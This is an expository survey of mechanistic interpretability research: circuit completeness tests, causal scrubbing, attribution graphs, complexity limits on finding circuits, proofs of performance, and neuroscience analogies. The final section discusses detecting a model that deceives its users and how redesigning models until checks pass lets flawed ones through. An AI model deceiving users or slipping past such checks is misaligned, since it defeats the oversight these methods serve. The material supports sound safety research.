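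Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular word positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a connection changes what one later part of the model receives from a head, rather than what every later part receives. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose from near the original 87% to well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the right name has a larger lead in the circuit than in the whole model, so parts outside the circuit normally reduce that lead. Scores were lower when they used resampled values instead of averages, and also when they ignored word positions.

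The average also hid large errors on individual sentences. If the model's logit difference were 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit's were 8 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit's average would also be 4. It would get a perfect score even though it gave both names equal logits on the second sentence. In the real data, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can arise when the whole model's logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by that difference. Still, a circuit that matches the model only on average doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

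They also showed that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny network that researchers had built from a known program instead of training it. At each position in a string, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs the positions of the characters, which it gets directly from the input. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling leaves this information intact, and the circuit can omit the connection that carries it. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection.

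Miller and colleagues found that three automated methods for finding circuits recovered this network's circuit perfectly when the methods and the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation. The methods had seemed to make mistakes in an earlier study, which compared their results, based on resampling, with a reference circuit based on zero ablation.

The disagreement comes from asking about different contrasts. Information about position is a background condition if the question is why the network's output was one half for this string rather than one third for another, but not if the question is how the network can calculate a proportion at all. Similarly, Miller and colleagues suggest using mean ablation to study how GPT-2 small selects the right name, and zero ablation to find the parts that make it produce a name in the first place. Two researchers can therefore report different circuits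 for the same sentences and both be correct, provided they state what they ablated and how.

### Causal scrubbing

A list of heads doesn't specify what information each head handles. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test more detailed claims. A researcher first states what each important part of the network represents. If the claim is right, swapping certain activations between inputs should not change how well the network performs, and causal scrubbing makes as many of those swaps as possible.

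Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and a later part, D, checks whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C are irrelevant. If this is right, A should do the same job on the input (5, 6, 7) as on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Researchers can therefore copy A's activation from one input to the other, and they can replace C's activation with its value on any input.

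A researcher who leaves a part out of any hypothesis of this kind is therefore predicting that the part doesn't matter. Its activity on this input should be no more useful than its activity on another.

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small language model with two layers of attention heads. They studied its induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Donkey Kong" appeared earlier in a text and "Donkey" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Kong". In the usual explanation, a head in the first layer labels each word with the word before it. The induction head then finds the word labeled "Donkey", which is "Kong", and copies it.

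The researchers tested separately what the induction heads copy, what they search for and how they recognise a match. After the swaps, 90% of the heads' contribution to the model's predictions remained in the test of copying, 51% in the test of searching and 79% in the test of recognising a match. When they tested all three claims together, only 35% remained.

Most of the shortfall came from influences that the original hypothesis left out. Other heads in the first layer also altered the information that the induction heads received, and the induction heads often used the last few words, not just the last one. A revised hypothesis that included these influences preserved 86%. Another version reached 91%, but it was less specific because it left several heads running normally without specifying what they did.

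At the extreme of this trade-off, someone could propose that every part of the network matters in exactly the way it does. This hypothesis is true but useless, because it permits no swaps and so always gets a perfect score. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps that could have lowered it.

False hypotheses can also pass such tests. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which an induction head adds 10 to a logit, a second head subtracts 3 and other parts add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the first head predicts the correct total because the omitted contributions cancel. If they always cancel, this circuit would also pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test, since removing the first head would leave both the circuit and the full model adding nothing to the logit. But the second head is relevant, because removing it alone would raise the total to 13. Passing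 the completeness test therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is complete.

Errors on different inputs can cancel too. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that adds up a list of numbers but always gets an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that it doesn't affect the model's answer. Replacing it with the last number from another list changes nothing half the time. A quarter of the time it removes the error, and a quarter of the time it doubles the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score. Checking each input separately would reveal the problem.

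A third weakness is that the test can't check what happens inside a step that the hypothesis treats as a single unit. If the hypothesis is only that a group of parts sorts a list, it will pass no matter which sorting procedure the parts use.

In the discussion below the same post, one of the method's developers regrets presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He would rather say that it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, since a false hypothesis can make a true prediction. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis. If some addition changes the predicted score a lot, the original left out something important. This would detect the cancelling heads, because adding only the second head would lower the prediction from 10 to 7. But they hadn't worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways.

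### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Researchers have also tried to confirm where a model stores a fact by editing the model there. If they know where the fact is stored, they should know where to change it. Editing methods such as ROME, which rewrites some of the connection strengths in one MLP layer, relied partly on this idea.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located each one by causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of about 92%. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much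 of the probability came back.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood, one layer at a time. Edits didn't work better in layers where tracing had found more of the fact, which they should have if tracing shows where to edit. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its changes, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had placed there. In most other layers, the tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

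ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, which may make the comparison unfair. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success varied much more in these tests, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing concerns where the model carries information about a fact when it processes a prompt, whereas editing concerns where a change can override that information, which may be possible in many places. They don't regard the tracing results as wrong, and they tested only two models on short factual statements. But their finding undermines a common argument for localisation, because changing a layer to produce a new answer isn't evidence that the layer supplied the old one. Similarly,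 an experimenter who can trigger a movement by stimulating a brain area hasn't shown that the area normally starts it.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Attention heads and MLPs are large parts that do many unrelated things, and even single neurons often respond to a mixture of concepts. Many researchers therefore now look for smaller units called features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features in *Circuit Tracing* to map how a model produces a particular word.

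The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Substituting it for the MLPs gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read. Their largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time.

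To match the model exactly on one prompt, researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are words in the prompt, active features and possible outputs, and each link shows how much one node directly contributes to another. The missing amounts appear as error nodes, which have links to later nodes but no incoming links, because the method can't show what produced them.

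When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", for example, the graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for that word's first letter, and from there to the output.

Error nodes improve on a simple list of parts because they show how much of the remainder is involved in a given answer. Ameisen and colleagues summarise this in a completeness score. For each node, they calculate the share of its input that comes from words and features rather than error nodes. They average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. If every node received 80% of its input from words and features, the score would be 0.8.

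Even a perfect score would not make the explanation complete, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. The graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved. The score does not reflect this omission, since attention patterns have no error nodes. In the "DAG" example, "National" seems to have little influence, and the researchers suspect that its main role is to affect attention. They also prune the graphs to make them readable, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour but can still leave tens of thousands of links.

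Adding the errors back also guarantees that the replacement matches the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. To check whether they do, the researchers strengthen or suppress features in the original model and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph. They report that the effects were mostly of the predicted kind, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, so others can now repeat such checks. It describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps only partially. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 small.

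### Models with fewer connections

Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyze. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, to be zero during training. They then removed as many parts as they could while maintaining performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well.

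The researchers tested these circuits in both directions. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the model ablated, and performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit. The second test would have shown that {A} was incomplete in the three-part system. The collapse makes a complete backup elsewhere in the model unlikely, but it doesn't rule out parts that contribute a little or that matter only in combination with parts of the circuit.

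Sparse models also make some omissions easier to justify. If the connection between two parts has a weight of zero, researchers don't need an experiment to show that neither part directly affects the other through that connection. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

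The models that most people use are dense. Gao and colleagues have experimented with training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. Even so, a circuit in the sparse model is at first only a hypothesis about the dense one, which may do the same task with additional parts.

### Testing the tools themselves

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to look for circuits, but an agent may recall a published circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small from published research, which it credits to the wrong organisation. If an agent can recall a circuit, finding it is poor evidence that the agent could find an unknown one, so researchers need to test agents on circuits that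 nobody has published.

Standards for human researchers are also unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues for standardised evaluation and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

One demanding test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. In 2026, Anthropic gave an AI agent the outputs of several interpretability tools and had it judge whether particular features of a prompt were causing a model's behaviour. The tools helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their outputs usually included descriptions of both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never included whether one caused the other. The agent therefore had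 to guess from correlations scattered through thousands of tokens.

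## Mathematical limits on finding and certifying a complete explanation

The tests in the last section check how well one proposed circuit fits a model's behaviour. They don't show whether a different circuit would fit equally well, how long a search for the best one would take, or whether anyone could prove that the rest of the model makes no difference. Researchers have studied these questions mathematically and in networks small enough to search completely.

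### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit inside it.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" compares two strategies for explaining a network. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what each of its units does. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for units whose activity matches its steps. A match counts only if changing those units alters the network's output in the same way that changing the matching step would alter the algorithm's output.

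Where-then-what yielded 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent ways to label its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations. What-then-where was tried with only two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. The other checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both fitted the same network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to its units.

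Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, possibly because they had less spare capacity, but adding tasks beyond four did not noticeably reduce the number further. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

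Some of these alternatives exist because the test for circuits was lenient. In the three-part system, any circuit that includes A or B reproduces the normal output, so six circuits pass. Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality tests would leave only {A, B}. Méloux and colleagues required circuits only to reproduce the output, so stricter tests would probably have rejected many of the 85. But those tests wouldn't show which algorithm the remaining units carry out.

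The result is a problem for anyone who explains a behaviour with one circuit and calls the other parts unrelated. Either {A} or {B} can serve as the explanation, and each leaves out a relevant part. A part's absence from one successful explanation is therefore weak evidence that it's unrelated to the behaviour. Its absence from every minimal circuit is stronger evidence but not conclusive, because a part that hinders the behaviour could be missing from all of them.

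Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to give a causal justification for leaving anything out. They also accept that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

### Alternative groups of neurons in language models

Language models are far too large to search exhaustively, but researchers can search a small part of one. Researchers at Goodfire had reported that a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after they removed 18 neurons. Yavuz (2026) asked in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

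Yavuz used three smaller models and 20 questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question that a model answered correctly and with enough confidence, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had when the model was given only the first step ("Which country?"). In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the first step's answer ("France") to the final answer ("Paris"). It never worked with 12 random neurons. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

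The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each reverse the model's preference. These separate subsets were more common when the model's initial confidence was lower, though Yavuz noticed this pattern only after looking at some of the data.

The subsets are ways to change an answer, and as Hase and colleagues found with stored facts, a change can work in a place that doesn't normally produce the answer. Still, someone who had found only one subset could easily have called it *the* circuit for the answer.

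### When different circuits amount to the same explanation

Two different lists of parts can describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence. They searched for circuits using common words, rare words and mixtures of the two, and repeated each search three times. The searches produced 75 circuits, many with different connections.

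Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of word also helped with the other kinds, which suggests that the models handle common and rare words more similarly than it first seemed. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, their tests detected the difference.

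The search method removes connections whose loss has little effect. If either of two connections can perform the same function, a small difference in the input can determine which one the method keeps. The 75 circuits may therefore be different selections from the same set of redundant routes. That would be reassuring about what the models compute, but it would also be a reason to include the other routes in the explanation rather than call them unrelated.

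In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To test whether two models share an explanation without having to find it, they make variants of each model that should work the same way as the original, then compare the variants' internal activity. If the models share an explanation, a variant of one should resemble the other model about as much as it resembles its own original.

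They checked this on networks built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. The networks used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method scored 0.01. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 models resembled one another, as did Pythia models, but the two families scored 0.13 with each other. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

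If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But Sun and Toneva make variants of a language model by altering parts outside its known circuit, because changing those parts shouldn't change the explanation. They therefore assume that someone has already identified the unrelated parts correctly. Their method also doesn't resolve the XOR case, in which two different algorithms fit one network.

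### A code that no smaller group reveals

Even if there is only one right explanation, it may be too hard to find. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025) imagine an animal that lifts its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Its brain has 60 neurons, each either active or silent, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns of activity, or about 10¹⁸, which is more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. The pattern is different every time, even for the same colour, but it always determines which limb moves. Ozkirli and colleagues argue that researchers might never find the rule, however many patterns they recorded.

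The example assumes that the code is "fully combinatorial", meaning that nobody can work out the colour from fewer than 60 neurons. If one neuron were always active for red and silent for green, researchers could ignore the other 59.

This assumption isn't enough to hide the rule. Suppose an even number of active neurons means red and an odd number means green. Any 59 neurons then reveal nothing, because the last one could make the total even or odd. But anyone who thought of counting the active neurons could confirm the rule with a few dozen recordings. If all patterns are equally likely, an even-or-odd rule is the only kind under which any 59 neurons carry no information. To stay hidden, a rule must have no regularity that researchers could exploit, and smaller groups of neurons must reveal too little for them to notice. Ozkirli and colleagues compare such a rule to encryption, which leaves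 a message in plain view but unreadable without the key.

A rule can also stay hidden after every relevant part has been found. Suppose an experimenter could switch one neuron at a time and watch which limb moved. Under the even-or-odd rule, every switch would change the response. Under a rule with no regularity, about half would. Either way, the experimenter would soon have a complete list of the relevant parts, all 60 neurons, but still could not say how they produce the behaviour.

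Real brains are easier to decode than this imaginary one. Haxby and colleagues could usually identify what people were looking at from a small part of the cortex, which would be impossible if the code required every neuron. Some stages may still be hard to decode. Ozkirli and colleagues note that an object's category is harder to decode from early visual areas than from later ones.

They also note that neuroscientists often get around such barriers by skipping a level. In Huntington's disease, the number of repeats in a short stretch of DNA is closely related to how severe the symptoms are and how early patients die, although researchers can't reliably use the affected brain tissue to predict deaths. The paper therefore doesn't treat complexity as the end of neuroscience. It adds that nobody could ever know that an explanation was impossible to find, though finding one would prove it was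 possible.

### The cost of searching for circuits

Researchers can inspect every part of an artificial network, but a search for the right circuit may still take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how the difficulty of various searches grows with the size of a multi-layer perceptron, a simpler network than a language model.

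Finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input is NP-hard. This means that no method can be both fast and correct for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Checking whether a proposed circuit gives the same output is quick, because researchers only have to run it. But if the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking it can take too long, because one unusual input is enough to break the match.

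Researchers can't test every combination of parts in a large system, and the hardness results also rule out any shortcut that would work for all networks. For many of these tasks, no fast method can even guarantee a result close to the best one. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had reached a similar conclusion about attempts to explain thinking by finding circuits. They argued that the difficulty would remain even if researchers overcame many other obstacles.

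However, the smallest circuit can be incomplete, as {A} is in the three-part system. A more relevant task is to check robustness, meaning whether a network keeps its output no matter which members of a chosen group are removed. If the group is everything outside the explanation, robustness is close to the evidence a critic would want. A single combination of removals that changes the output disproves robustness, but proving it requires ruling out every such combination. That is also intractable in general, though it's easy for a small group, such as Yavuz's 12 neurons.

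These worst-case results imply that no fast method works on every network, but one may still work on the networks people train. Hardness proofs usually rely on cases constructed to encode a known hard problem, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling and chip-checking problems that are NP-hard in general, because the cases they meet have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues show that some circuit searches can be translated into problems that already have good practical solution methods.

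Researchers can also settle for a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but has at least one part it can't work without. To find one, they can put all the parts in a line and remove the first half. If the rest still works, they remove more, and if it doesn't, they put some back, halving the range of possibilities each time. For 1,000 parts, about ten tests are enough. Finding an essential part may be useful to someone who wants to control the network, but the circuit may also include hundreds of parts that do nothing.

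Removing parts one at a time until every remaining part is needed for the right output gives a smaller circuit, but not always the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network in which three parts together give the right output and removing any one of them makes it wrong. Two of the three cancel each other out, so the third gives the right output alone if both are removed. Someone who tested only single removals would conclude that all three were needed.

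Heuristic methods may find good circuits in practice despite these limits. But researchers rarely know what the best circuit is, so they usually can't tell how close a heuristic method has come to it.

### Assuming the worst about the remainder

Instead of searching for a better circuit, one can prove how much harm the unexplained parts could do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof has to account for the effect of every weight. They use the explanation to simplify the calculation for the parts it covers, and assume that the remaining parts behave in the most damaging way they could, which they call pessimal ablation.

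Suppose the explained parts of a model give the right answer a lead of 5 points over any other, and each unexplained part can raise or lower that lead by up to 1 point. With four unexplained parts, the lead is at least 1, so the answer is guaranteed to be right. With six, the lead could be as low as −1, so the proof no longer guarantees the right answer. A proof of this kind covers every combination of effects from the unexplained parts, including rare harmful ones that the ablations described earlier can miss.

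Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 very small models, each with one layer and one attention head. The models had to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and they got about 99.9% of the possible sequences right. The attention head gave more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copied the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers made almost no difference.

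The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them illustrate the trade-off:

| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also uses the detailed account of how attention and copying work | 70.2% | about 2 million |

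Running the model on every input gives an exact result but explains nothing. The proof in the middle row uses a mathematical property of these models to reduce the number of sequences to check. For example, suppose the model is right on all sequences made from 50, 7 and 12 and all sequences made from 50, 7 and 30, with 50 still the largest number and 7 still in last place. It must then also be right on 12, 30, 50, 7. The shortest proof in the table relies on more of the explanation and so needs even fewer checks, but its guarantee is weaker because the explanation isn't exactly true of the model.

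*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that explanations can be graded by the proofs they permit. A good explanation should permit a short proof that guarantees close to the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was stronger for models in which the simple attention rule described more of what the head did.

But a weak guarantee doesn't prove that the unexplained parts matter. When the researchers left one trick out of the shortest proof in the table, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the models and the explanation were the same. The trick keeps the proof from adding up worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a model contributes 10 points on Mondays and 0 on Tuesdays, and another contributes 0 on Mondays and 10 on Tuesdays. Together they always contribute 10, but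 a proof that takes the worst day for each part separately would count them as contributing 0.

Even a strong guarantee doesn't establish that an explanation includes every relevant part. In the three-part system, someone could prove that the output is always 1 while A works, whatever B and C do. The proof would be short, exact and correct, and useful for safety because it shows that B and C can't disrupt the normal result. But it would leave out the fact that B can produce the output without A.

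### How small errors add up

The largest obstacle to longer proofs is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The attention rule in their models comes from multiplying several tables of weights. They could replace the final product with a much simpler one and lose very little, but when they simplified each table separately and assumed the small errors would combine in the worst way, their upper bound on the total error was far larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

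Deeper models make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model with one set of features. People had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each task, whereas this procedure could in principle work for any model that has a crosscoder. It limits the error at each layer as follows:

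*ε*ₗ ≤ *K* × *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *e*ₗ

Here *ε*ₗ is the largest possible error after layer *l*, *K* is the largest factor by which the layer could magnify an error it receives, and *e*ₗ is the error that layer adds. If each layer could double the error it receives and added 0.01, the largest possible error after ten layers would be about 10, roughly a thousand times the error added by one layer.

Part of the new error arises because an explanation that treats features separately leaves out interactions between features that affect the same neuron at once. The researchers reduced this error by training crosscoders in which one feature dominated each neuron. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, these crosscoders preserved about 60% of the performance of the model's MLP layers, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders. The guarantees were still useless for a whole model, though not for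 a single MLP layer.

Hadad and colleagues can certify that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the whole network's output when the parts outside the circuit take any activity they would have across a continuous range of inputs. Testing samples can't guarantee this, because the circuit may fail in a case that wasn't sampled. In their experiments, circuits found by sampling could fail after extremely small changes. The guarantee covers only the chosen inputs and range, and they tested the method on image-recognition networks, not language models.

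In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied similar methods to the replacement networks that researchers use to read a language model's features. For each layer of GPT-2, they proved an upper limit on how far the replacement could differ from the original when words were swapped for synonyms, and they searched for inputs that made the difference as large as possible. Both the limit and the largest difference they found rose in the later layers, so the growing gap there is real and not just the result of a loose upper limit.

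Training a replacement network with this test in mind reduced the upper limit by about 90% in one layer. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 after a change of wording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable. It changed its predicted next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

They had to check each layer separately, using a range of activity estimated from examples, because current methods can't track all possible inputs through a whole language model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, so that unlikely combinations of errors don't dominate the result. Such estimates could cover larger models, but they would no longer rule out a rare case in which the unexplained parts change the answer.

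## How much computational neuroscience and AI interpretability each try to explain

Nobody can yet prove that the unexplained parts of a large language model are harmless, let alone those of a brain, so researchers have to decide how much of a system to explain. Computational neuroscientists, who build mathematical models of the nervous system, usually choose one phenomenon, describe a few parts that could produce it, and treat the rest of the brain as input or noise. Some interpretability researchers hope to explain an entire network.

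### How the eyes hold still

When someone looks to one side, muscles have to keep pulling on each eye or it will drift back towards the centre. But the command that moves the eyes lasts only a fraction of a second, so the brain has to store where they should point. The usual explanation is that a group of neurons sustain their activity by exciting one another. *Trading places*, a 2026 essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, uses this arrangement, called a line attractor, as an example of a causal mechanism.

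A minimal model needs one equation:

*τ* × d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *w* × *r* + *I*

Here *r* is the group's activity, measured from its level when the eyes look straight ahead, and d*r*/d*t* is how fast it changes. The constant *τ* sets how quickly the activity would fade by itself, *w* is the strength of the neurons' feedback to one another, and *I* is the command from elsewhere in the brain.

If *w* is exactly 1, the first two terms on the right cancel, and the activity changes only while a command is arriving. A brief command moves it to a new level, where it stays. If the feedback is slightly too weak, the activity falls to about 37% of its starting level in *τ*/(1 − *w*) seconds. If *τ* is 0.1 seconds, this takes one second when *w* is 0.9 and ten seconds when *w* is 0.99. If *w* is above 1, the activity grows by itself and the eyes drift outwards.

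Suppose two neurons each get half of their feedback from themselves and half from the other. The difference between their activities soon fades, but their average persists. The steady states form a line on a graph of one neuron's activity against the other's, and activity that strays from the line returns to it. This is why such a network is called a line attractor. A larger group can work the same way, so one number can describe the activity of many neurons.

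This model represents most of the brain only through *I*. The frontal eye fields and the superior colliculus help produce the command, but the model doesn't cover how they choose a target. That omission doesn't matter for explaining why the eyes stay where they are rather than drifting back, but it does for explaining why the person looked there.

A modeller might represent any other influences as noise, and experimenters can check that assumption. Nothing in the model corrects an error along the line, so random disturbances should add up to a slow, unpredictable drift. If the eyes always drifted the same way after a loud sound, the modeller could no longer treat hearing as noise.

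The feedback term can also include contributions from other regions, because *w* would be the same whether the feedback stayed within the group or passed through another region. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that the group can hold gaze steady alone. Something also has to keep *w* close to 1. If another region does this, that region belongs in an explanation of why gaze remains steady over a lifetime, even if it does nothing during a particular glance.

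### Simulating a whole brain

A minority of modellers include far more of the brain. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, discusses two such projects. Blue Brain simulated columns of cortex in biological detail. Chris Eliasmith's SPAUN connects simulated neurons into a system that performs eight tasks.

Miłkowski argues that a large simulation explains little unless its builders identify the phenomenon they want it to explain. Otherwise there is nothing definite to compare its behaviour with, and no way to judge whether it is complete. SPAUN's eight tasks provide a basis for comparison. A simulation of a piece of cortex also needs one, however detailed it is.

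He also defends several kinds of simplification, such as modelling only one of the things a mechanism does or combining many factors into one variable, as *w* does in the model of gaze. Without such simplifications, a model could become as complex as the brain and just as hard to understand, a problem known as Bonini's paradox.

The fruit-fly simulation described earlier covers a whole brain and makes predictions that researchers have tested in living flies. It is still simplified, because it leaves out some relevant properties of the neurons it includes.

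Even a perfect simulation would leave much to explain. Anyone with a language model's weights already has a perfect simulation of it, since running a copy reproduces everything the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every number in such a network and can change any of them, yet don't understand how it works. If neuroscientists ever completed a simulation of a human brain, they would be in much the same position.

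### One behaviour or a whole network

Interpretability researchers can simplify a network by explaining a small part in detail or by describing all of it coarsely. The first approach is like a street plan of one district, which shows every alley there and nothing outside. The second is like a road map of the country, which includes every town but shows all the addresses in a town as a single dot. Mathematically, the street plan is like a subset and the road map is like a quotient.

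The indirect-object circuit is a detailed account of a small part of a language model, and it predicts the model's behaviour fairly closely on one kind of sentence. A coarse account of an image-recognition network might be that its early layers detect edges and curves, which later layers combine into objects. This covers the whole network and a huge range of images, but it doesn't predict the exact output for any of them. A coarse account can also help researchers find gaps in a detailed one, for example by dividing the network into modules so that they can see which ones they haven't studied.

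The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer the whole network, which means describing every part in detail. The table compares this with the other aims in both fields.

| Aim | Example | Treatment of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Model one phenomenon in a brain | Line attractor for steady gaze | Input or noise |
| Simulate a whole brain | Simulation of the fly's brain | Included, with simplified properties |
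| Explain one behaviour of a network | Indirect-object circuit | Ablated to test the circuit, but not explained |
| Describe a whole network coarsely | Edges and curves, then objects | Grouped into large units |
| Reverse-engineer a whole network | Not yet achieved for a large model | Ideally, nothing remains |

### The value of missing nothing

The main argument for the most ambitious aim comes from AI safety. Researchers can show that a model is deceiving its users by finding a single mechanism for deception, but to show that it isn't, they have to rule out such a mechanism anywhere in the network. On this view, most of a method's value for safety comes from guaranteeing that researchers haven't missed anything.

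Gaps are especially dangerous if developers keep redesigning a model until the method finds no problems. Suppose a method catches nine in ten flawed models and never flags a sound one. If 50 of 100 candidate models are flawed, 50 sound models and five flawed ones will pass, so one in 11 of those that pass is flawed. If 90 are flawed, ten sound models and nine flawed ones will pass, so nearly half of those that pass are flawed. If all 100 are flawed, developers who keep trying will eventually get a flawed model that passes.

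The same arithmetic shows that an incomplete method can be useful. In the first case, the method reduced the share of flawed models from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11.

Krueger (2022) also questioned the ambitious aim in *Cars and Elephants*, arguing that if researchers could understand a network's parts well enough to make it safe, they might do better to build a safe system from parts they understood. In Krueger's analogy, repairing a broken car is easier than turning a healthy elephant into a safe vehicle. John Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to build such a system, and that people study existing networks partly to learn the principles they would need.

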